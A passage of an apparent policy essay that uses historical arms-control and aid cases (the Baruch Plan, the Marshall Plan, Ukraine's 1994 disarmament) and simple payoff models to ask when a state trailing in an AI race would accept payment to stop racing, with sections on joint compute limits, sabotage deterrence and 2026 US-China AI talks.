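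Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that withdrawal made sense for the navy, whose job was to oppose limits that endangered the country, but that civilian leaders should have overruled it. He blames their failure to do so on defects in Japan's system of civilian control dating from the nineteenth century. The Naval Institute's account gives more weight to international changes. By the mid-1930s, governments had found that spending on warships could revive an economy, and fleets had become a measure of national status.

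Status probably mattered a good deal, because leaving the treaty also had a military disadvantage. It freed the United States to fortify its Pacific islands, which Katō had worked hard to prevent. The navy could answer that Roosevelt was already building the American fleet up to its treaty limits, so Japan's position was worsening anyway. The bargain lasted only as long as its supporters in Tokyo could control their admirals, so Waltz's worry about a partner's future governments applies to the weaker side of a deal as well.

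### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. In the same speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed that the authority also spread the peacetime benefits, such as research reactors and, to some extent, electric power. Other countries would get help with civilian atomic energy and give up the chance to build a bomb.

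The difficulty was the timetable. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only once the control system was operating and punishments were in place. Well before then, the authority would need to survey the world's uranium, and its inspectors would need free access to every country. Baruch left the exact stages to later negotiation, but the Soviet Union would clearly have had to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs.

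Baruch also insisted that no country be allowed to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in a body where the United States could usually count on a majority.

Baruch explained that the United States would not disarm first because a state needs "more than words to reassure it" before it gives up "any winning weapons". The argument applied equally to the Soviet Union, which would have had only American promises to rely on during the transition.

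Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and would work out controls separately. The United States would then have given up its bombs with little assurance that nobody else was building any. In December the commission approved a version of the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

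Several explanations fit this refusal. Soviet leaders objected to the veto rule and the order of the steps. They also ran a secretive police state and regarded inspectors with wide powers as interference in its internal affairs. Or Stalin may simply have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes how, within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build one.

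The Soviet Union also had a good alternative, since it could build its own bomb. As early as September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, estimated that the United States and Britain had a head start of three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Their estimate was almost exactly right. The American monopoly fell far short of military dominance, because the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and the Red Army occupied half of Europe. A government that expects to catch up in four years, and can probably survive until then, has little reason to give up that chance in return for help with power stations.

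All of these explanations predict the same outcome, so the case cannot show how much each mattered. In particular, it cannot show whether better terms would have worked, because nobody offered Stalin a plan in which the United States gave up its bombs first or both sides acted at the same time.

The authority would have spread its plants around the world, which might have protected the Soviet Union better than the plan's critics allowed. Baruch thought that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but that one which seized a plant might need only 12 months. He mentioned this as a danger, but it also meant that if the agreement had collapsed after the plants were built, the Soviet Union could have taken over the one on its soil and been about a year from a bomb. Data centres built in a trailing state might give it similar protection, provided they were built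 before that state had dismantled its own programme.

### American money for Europe, 1947

On 5 June 1947 George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, offered American aid for Europe's recovery if the Europeans would draw up a joint programme. The United States spent $12 billion on this aid between 1948 and 1950, and Britain received the largest share, $2.7 billion, according to *What's the context* (2017), an article by the British Foreign Office's historians.

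Western European governments accepted eagerly. Britain and France badly needed the credits, and the offer didn't require them to give up any weapons or research. The United States was already far stronger than they were, and they feared the Soviet Union much more. Two years later they joined the Americans in NATO. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and France did so in 1960. France had to accept the recovery of German industry, which it had hoped to limit, but the American alliance made a stronger Germany less frightening. The episode seems to be a fair precedent for a middle power allied to an AI leader, but a poor one for a rival.

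*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) reconstructs the Soviet decision from archives that opened after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Soviet government was interested at first. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the Soviet embassies in Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to encourage those governments to ask to take part in the programme, and he took more than a hundred people to the opening talks in Paris.

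A report by the economist Evgenii Varga may have encouraged him. Varga thought the United States had to lend abroad to avoid a slump at home, even if it was never repaid. His reasoning implied that a skilled negotiator might get the credits without accepting harsh conditions.

Molotov had instructions to find out how much money was available and on what terms. He was to ask for separate aid to each country and to oppose any joint plan that would hold back industry in Eastern Europe or restore its old economic relations with the West. Britain and France wanted a committee to coordinate all the national requests. On 30 June Molotov received an intelligence report that the British and Americans had already agreed on the main points. They regarded Germany as the key to recovery and would oppose reparations to the Soviet Union from current German production. Molotov walked out of the talks two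 days later.

Soviet policy towards its neighbours then changed within days. On 5 July Molotov told the Eastern European communist leaders to send delegations to the next conference, disrupt it and leave. By the night of 7 July he was telling them to stay away. Czechoslovakia had already agreed to attend, so Stalin summoned its leaders to Moscow, told them the matter was "a question of friendship" and got them to withdraw their acceptance. Finland, which had no communist government, stayed away too.

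Stalin seems to have refused mainly because he feared a loss of his own, not because his rival would gain more. Poland and Czechoslovakia still had coalition governments, and their enthusiasm for the aid showed how easily American money might draw them westwards. A larger payment to Moscow would not have restored its hold on Czechoslovakia. In the earlier formula, this loss belongs in L, the security a state loses through a deal, and not in k.

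Parrish and Narinsky also give reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union ever received a serious offer. The British and French foreign ministers each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped Moscow would decline. They had invited the Soviets mainly to avoid trouble with the left at home. Marshall had named no sum, and Stalin complained that the credits were "very uncertain". The case therefore provides little evidence of how a rival would respond to a large and sincere offer.

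Historians have long disagreed about who was to blame. Early American accounts described the Soviet refusal as the act of a frustrated aggressor, while later critics saw it as a socialist state's attempt to avoid absorption into a capitalist economy. Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe argue in *Tragedy of American diplomacy* that American policy was at least as responsible as Soviet conduct for dividing Europe. Parrish thinks that both sides were acting defensively and that Soviet leaders feared American economic power because they knew how weak the Soviet Union was.

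Narinsky agrees that control of Eastern Europe came first for the Soviets, but calls the walkout "a serious diplomatic blunder" because it gave the plan's organisers what they wanted. The French foreign minister later said that Molotov had "chosen the only way to lose for sure" when he could have stayed in without losing anything.

Ideology alone doesn't easily explain the Soviet hesitation in June and July. It may still have shaped how Soviet officials read the offer, and Parrish had no record of what Stalin and his closest colleagues said to each other. Officials who had seen colleagues purged in the 1930s also had good reason to exaggerate their suspicion in their reports.

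After the United States offered the Marshall Plan, Stalin set up the Cominform to coordinate the European communist parties, and by the end of 1948 communists had eliminated most legal opposition in Eastern Europe. Strikes against the plan in France and Italy pushed both governments closer to the United States. A state leading in AI that offered transfers to its rival's partners might provoke a similar reaction, even if it saw the transfers as simple generosity.

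### Ukraine's warheads, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, making up the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukrainian troops guarded the weapons, but Ukraine could not readily use them because Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine would have had to replace the control system and find a way to maintain warheads that Russian factories had serviced.

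Ukraine still bargained hard. In November 1993 its parliament approved an arms-reduction treaty on conditions that would have left more than half of the warheads in place, and asked for money and security guarantees. Two months later the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed in a Trilateral Statement that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to compensate it for the uranium in the weapons, and the United States would help pay to dismantle missiles and silos.

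The security half of the bargain followed in December 1994 in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it, but they did not promise to defend it. If anyone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, or threatened to, the three countries would ask the UN Security Council, where Russia had a veto, to help it. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations, has explained that the United States chose the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a commitment like the one it had made to its NATO allies.

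Cost is one explanation for Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. Prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993, and the country could barely pay for Russian gas. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had also turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and their parliament had declared before independence that Ukraine intended to become a non-nuclear state. In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the scholar Mariana Budjeryn stresses that Ukraine wanted other countries to accept it as a legitimate new state, and that keeping the weapons would have made it an outcast.

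Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because it could not hold off Russia with conventional forces and no other country would give it a meaningful guarantee. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Vladimir Putin argued that year that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state to which Russia had made no binding promises. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain have sent weapons and money, but no troops to fight.

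Mearsheimer was right about the guarantee, but that doesn't mean Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Trying to take control of them might have brought sanctions or a Russian attack in the 1990s, and nobody can know whether a poor and isolated Ukraine would have had a working deterrent twenty years later.

Ukraine received its reactor fuel and the last warheads left in 1996, so the material half of the bargain was complete within a few years. The promise about borders failed later. It had no end date and depended on Russian restraint long after Ukraine had handed over the weapons it had bargained with. An AI deal could fail in the same way even if every instalment arrived on time.

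### What separates acceptance from refusal

The four cases contain five main decisions, because Western Europe and the Soviet Union gave different answers in 1947.

| Decision | Prospects without the deal | Protection if the deal went wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1922 | An arms race it would probably lose | Its fleet, and an American fleet without nearby bases | Accepted, later left |
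| Soviet Union, 1946 | Its own bomb within a few years | A large army, but no bomb | Refused |
| Western Europe, 1947 | Economic crisis | Its own forces, and soon an American alliance | Accepted |
| Soviet Union, 1947 | Slow recovery, with a firm hold on Eastern Europe | A large army, but less reliable neighbours | Refused |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Isolation, and weapons it could not readily use | Written assurances | Accepted, later invaded |

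The states that accepted had poor alternatives, while the Soviet Union both times thought it could do better alone. This fits Lieshout's criticism that Grieco's formula neglects what happens without a deal. It also suggests that a trailing state's estimate of its chances in the race may matter more than the size of the payment.

Protection only partly explains why governments accepted these offers. Japan's case suggests that it can win over a reluctant government. But Ukraine accepted with almost no protection, though it had asked for much more, which shows that a government in enough trouble may sign without it.

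The pattern is tidy partly because there are only five decisions. An irrelevant yes-or-no question, with each answer as random as a coin toss, would perfectly separate the three acceptances from the two refusals one time in 16. If someone tried ten such questions, the chance that at least one would do this is nearly half. The decisions also aren't independent, since Stalin made both refusals.

Historians pay more attention to famous failures than to quiet compliance, so the choice of cases also affects how often such offers seem to work. About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but five of them joined as countries without nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the help that members of such agreements get with civilian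 nuclear energy and chemistry as a way to encourage states to join. Counting each of these states as an acceptance would exaggerate how easily states can be persuaded to accept a weaker position, because most of them had no prospect of a bomb and many had a nuclear-armed ally. In that respect they resemble middle powers more than a close rival.

Adding the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement instead would make such deals look riskier. Wasil and colleagues describe this agreement, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and opened it to inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and brought the sanctions back, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran continued to comply for a while and then gradually stopped. It still had the engineers and equipment to expand its programme again, but a state that had been out of an AI race for several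 years might not have what it needed to rejoin.

None of these governments had to decide whether a payment could make up for a rival's lasting military dominance. Japan kept a fleet that could fight, the Soviet Union kept its army and its nuclear weapons programme, and Western Europe was dealing with a friendly power. Ukraine came closest, because the nuclear weapons it gave up were its only possible answer to Russia's. But Ukraine had never been able to fire them, whereas a state asked to leave an AI race would be giving up systems it already used and knew how to improve.

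## When a trailing state would accept the transfer

A government offered money to leave an AI race has to compare two uncertain futures. If it accepts, it may get the money, but its rival will become dominant. If it refuses, it may win the race, or it may lose and face the same dominant rival without the money. A short formula can combine these possibilities, though the numbers used here are invented for illustration because no government could measure the formula's terms precisely.

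Let T be the value of the transfer and r the chance that the leading state actually pays it, which depends mostly on the safeguards in the deal. Let L be what the trailing state expects to lose to a dominant rival, through concessions or worse. (Earlier, L meant only the security that a state lost by signing. Here it is the whole loss from a rival's dominance, however that comes about.) Accepting is worth

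rT − L

If the state races, it has a chance q of winning a prize worth G. If it loses, it suffers L and gets no transfer. Racing costs c either way, so it is worth

qG − (1 − q)L − c

Most of L appears in both expressions and cancels out. The state should accept when

rT > q(G + L) − c

Suppose the offer is 60, the prize is 100, racing costs 10 and the trailing state has a 20% chance of winning. If L is 20, the right-hand side is 0.2 × 120 − 10 = 14, so the state should accept if the chance of payment is above 14/60, or about 0.23. If L is 250, the right-hand side is 60, so accepting would be no better than racing even if payment were certain, and the state should refuse if payment is less than certain.

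With L at 250, accepting is worth −190 if the money arrives, the same as racing. The state has an 80% chance of losing the race, so it already expects to lose 200 to its rival's dominance. Accepting raises that expected loss by 50, and only this increase counts against the offer. A politician who cited the full 250 as a reason to refuse would be blaming the deal for a loss that would probably happen anyway.

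If the state has no chance of winning, it should accept any positive payment, since refusing would not prevent its rival's dominance. It should stop racing even without a payment, because stopping saves it 10.

The table gives the highest chance of winning at which the state should still accept an offer of 60.

| Loss from a dominant rival (L) | Payment is certain | Payment has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
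| 20 | 58% | 33% |
| 250 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 4% |

A government that believes a rival's dominance would end its independence might keep racing even with a one in ten chance of winning.

### What the leading state would pay

The leading state can make the same calculation. If it has the same stakes as its rival, it gets G − T by paying and winning unopposed, and (1 − q)G − qL − c by racing. It should therefore be willing to pay up to q(G + L) + c, which is 80 when L is 250. A guaranteed payment between 60 and 80 would then suit both states.

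Fear of dominance raises the trailing state's price, but it raises the amount the leading state will pay just as much, because the leading state could lose the race too. A deal can still fail if the trailing state doubts it will be paid. If r is below 0.75, it needs a promise of more than 80. A deal can also fail if the two states disagree about how likely each is to win. If the leading state thinks its rival has a 5% chance, it will pay at most 27.5, but a rival that thinks its chance is 30% will want at least 95. Each government may then think the other is bargaining in bad faith.

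### Terms that change the loss

In the formula, a rival's dominance does the same harm to a state that signed as to a state that raced and lost, but a deal could reduce or increase the harm to a state that signs. Suppose L is 250 for a state that loses the race. If the terms protect a state that signs and reduce its loss to 200, the payment it needs falls from 60 to 10. If they weaken its defences and raise its loss to 300, the payment it needs rises to 110. Each unit of protection is therefore worth as much to the trailing state as a unit of certain payment, and more than a unit of promised payment that might never arrive.

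The leading state can also weaken its own offer by being generous to losers, because a rival then has less reason to stop racing. Suppose a state that raced and lost was still sure to receive 30. With L at 20, this adds 24 to the value of racing, and the state would need a 0.63 chance of being paid, up from 0.23, to accept an offer of 60. Sharing with everyone may still be good policy for other reasons.

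### A disaster that would hurt both sides

So far the worst outcome considered has been a rival's victory. A race might also end in a disaster that harms everyone, such as an AI system that nobody can control. Suppose racing makes a disaster five percentage points more likely than accepting does, and a disaster would leave the trailing state worse off by another 1,000 whoever won. The payment it needs in order to accept then falls by 50. With L at 250, it would accept a guaranteed payment of just over 10.

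This reasoning works only if the risk falls when the trailing state stops. If the leading state would build the same systems just as carelessly without a competitor, stopping does not lower the risk and the price stays at 60.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) explains why a competitor can make the leader less careful. In its model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its project succeeds without causing a disaster.

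A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. It gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, much as in Stafford and colleagues' race model. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3. The second team's payoff is then about s − 0.3, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These payoffs are equal when s = 0.3/e. If the leader is any more careful than that, the second team does better by overtaking it.

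| Second team's enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

A transfer that made losing less bad would reduce the trailing state's enmity, and the leader could then be more careful. In this version of the model only the second team's enmity matters, so paying that team would be enough. Armstrong and colleagues don't model payments. They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

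Money might not lower enmity much, though. A government that fears for its independence would start with enmity near 1, and making its citizens richer would not remove that fear. The model also leaves out states that would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.

In the paper's model, knowing more about capabilities can also make disaster more likely, which is a problem for anyone designing a deal. With two teams at an enmity of 1, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67% if both teams know both. Both states would learn from inspections who was ahead, and they would still know it if the deal collapsed and the race resumed.

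### Joint limits instead of a payment

Both states could instead agree to stop. A joint limit that prevented either state from becoming dominant, with no payment between them, would be worth zero to the trailing state on the scale used here, while the transfer is worth rT − L. The trailing state should therefore prefer the transfer if the expected payment, rT, is larger than L, and the joint limit if it is smaller. With a certain payment of 60, it should accept the transfer when L is 20, but when L is 250 the joint limit is better by 190.

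The most detailed proposal of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level some existing models exceed. Runs above 10²² would need approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes.

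Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. That loss would be a large part of the plan's appeal to China and is the main reason an American government might refuse it.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask when a leading state would join such a treaty. Their report is about a proposed security processor that would let states verify what an AI chip had been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In their model, keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each state. Winning a race is worth W, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If P is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and v is a state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the state prefers the treaty when

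W × (1 − P) × v < 1

In the main example, W is 1.5 and P is 10%. The treaty is then stable as long as neither state thinks it would have more than a 74% chance of winning if it cheated first. Fast detection should keep that chance much closer to 50%.

Entering the treaty is harder, because one state starts ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join for plausible values of W and P. With the values in their own example, it would not join, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader and joining is worth 1. The leader would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

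Their remedy is for the trailing state to offer the leader concessions. In this example, racing is worth only 0.27 to the trailing state, so it gains 0.73 from the treaty and could easily give up enough to cover the leader's shortfall of 0.08. Benefits would go from the trailing state to the leader, whereas in most benefit-sharing proposals they go from the leader to the trailing state. A trailing state that fears dominance might do better to offer concessions in exchange for a joint limit than to accept benefits in exchange for leaving the race.

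Aarne and Petrie admit that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, since most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If defeat were worth 0.3, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the trailing state. A deal would still be possible, but the trailing state would have to concede more. The result is also very sensitive to W, which a leader that cared a great deal about relative power would put well above 1.5.

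The chips might help enforce payment. In one version of the scheme, the chips stop working unless the main states regularly approve new software for them. Aarne and Petrie observe that states could use this veto to press for a fairer distribution of benefits. A trailing state with a veto could respond to a missed payment by letting the leader's chips stop working, which would raise r considerably. But a state that had secretly removed this restriction from its own chips could refuse approval and disable everyone else's.

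Joint limits may also end. Finke recommends requiring states to give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that the members have time to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. But a trailing member would see a risk in the same clause, because if the leader had kept its seven-month lead during the agreement, it could give notice and restart ahead.

### Sabotage as an alternative

A state that cannot win the race may still be able to stop someone else from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each side would threaten to disable the other's project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, a physical attack on data centres.

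Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing the leading state's dominance, and the saboteur loses 50 through retaliation and other damage. With L at 250, sabotage is worth −0.5 × 250 − 50 = −175. Accepting the transfer is worth rT − 250, so the state needs an expected payment of at least 75, even if it has no chance of winning the race. With L at 20, sabotage is worth −60, which is worse than the −20 from accepting dominance without payment, so the state will again accept any positive payment.

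This matters most for a country such as Russia, which has many nuclear weapons and a weak AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They think such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Its chance of winning the race would then be a poor guide to how large a transfer it would require.

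Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues argue that the threat might not deter a state from building superintelligence, because giving up the project would lose it about as much as a successful attack would. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily to harden its data centres, and that doing so would reveal its intentions. Their reply shows that the threat could slow a determined leading state, but not that it would stop one.

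States have carried out such attacks before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It adds that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

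A trailing state could also take the transfer and keep its ability to sabotage in reserve. It would then lose less by signing, much as it would with better defences. The leading state might accept this if it had no plans to dominate anyone, although it would be paying a rival that could still destroy its most valuable machines.

### A close nuclear rival

For a country a few months behind, a draw may be the most likely good result of racing. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning and a 40% chance of staying close enough that neither side becomes dominant. A draw brings no prize, but it avoids L. With L at 250, the chance of a draw raises the expected payment China needs from 60 to 160, which is more than the whole prize. China could therefore have good reason to refuse the transfer even if it expects the United States to stay ahead.

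If China trusts its nuclear deterrent, L may be closer to 20, and China needs only 22. A close rival with a secure arsenal will accept a much smaller transfer. American missile defences or submarine tracking that threatened that arsenal could raise the required transfer far beyond anything Washington would pay.

Official statements in late 2026 are about shared dangers and contain little about sharing wealth. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

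The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The Chinese state news agency's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions.

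Relative gains should be a small obstacle to an agreement like this, because keeping a human in charge of an attack leaves the gap between the two countries roughly as it was. Bessent made much the same point when he said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Relative gains would be a larger obstacle to limits that did affect the gap. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict China's use of rented computing power.

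Bessent also said that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind". If Washington believes this, it will think China is unlikely to win and see little reason to pay much. Beijing may be more optimistic, or at least expect a draw. None of these statements includes an offer of money for stopping or a request for one.

### An ally of the leading state

An ally has less to fear from the leader's dominance and might even be safer because of it. Suppose the ally's chance of winning is 5% and L is 20. The right-hand side of the condition is then −4, so the ally should accept any positive payment. Even if it lost faith in the alliance and put L at 250, it would need an expected payment of only 7.5, because it would be so unlikely to win the race.

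That price is low more because the ally is in a weak position than because it trusts the leader. Several allies could strengthen their position by pooling their programmes. If this raised their joint chance of winning to 20%, they would have the same bargaining power as the rival in the first example, but they would have to agree on how to divide the money.

Cash also doesn't address allies' worry that the leader could lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, because a loss of control would threaten everyone. An ally's withdrawal from the race would do little to make the leader more careful, since the leader was never worried about losing to it. The ally might sensibly ask for a smaller transfer and the right to inspect the leader's safety tests.

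### A distant non-aligned state

A distant country with no frontier programme has nothing to gain by holding out, because it has no chance of winning and its refusal would not weaken the leading state. It should accept any transfer that does it no other harm. However, it may not be offered one, since nobody needs to pay it to stop competing.

The leading state may want something else, such as minerals, diplomatic support or customers. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes an American policy that treats AI as a race to be won and promotes American chips and models around the world, partly for the leverage they bring. A subsidised data centre offered under that policy could create a dependence the recipient would otherwise have avoided. If the recipient values the loss from that dependence at 15 and thinks the subsidy has a 50% chance of lasting, it should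 ask for a subsidy worth at least 30.

A trailing state may get more by inviting a competing offer. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China supports a "fair and equitable" system of AI governance with the United Nations as the main channel, which would at least let smaller states take part. A country that can choose between two suppliers also has some protection if one stops paying. That protection would disappear if the race ended with a single dominant state, so a non-aligned country has reason to take its payment early and avoid a contract that ties it to one side.
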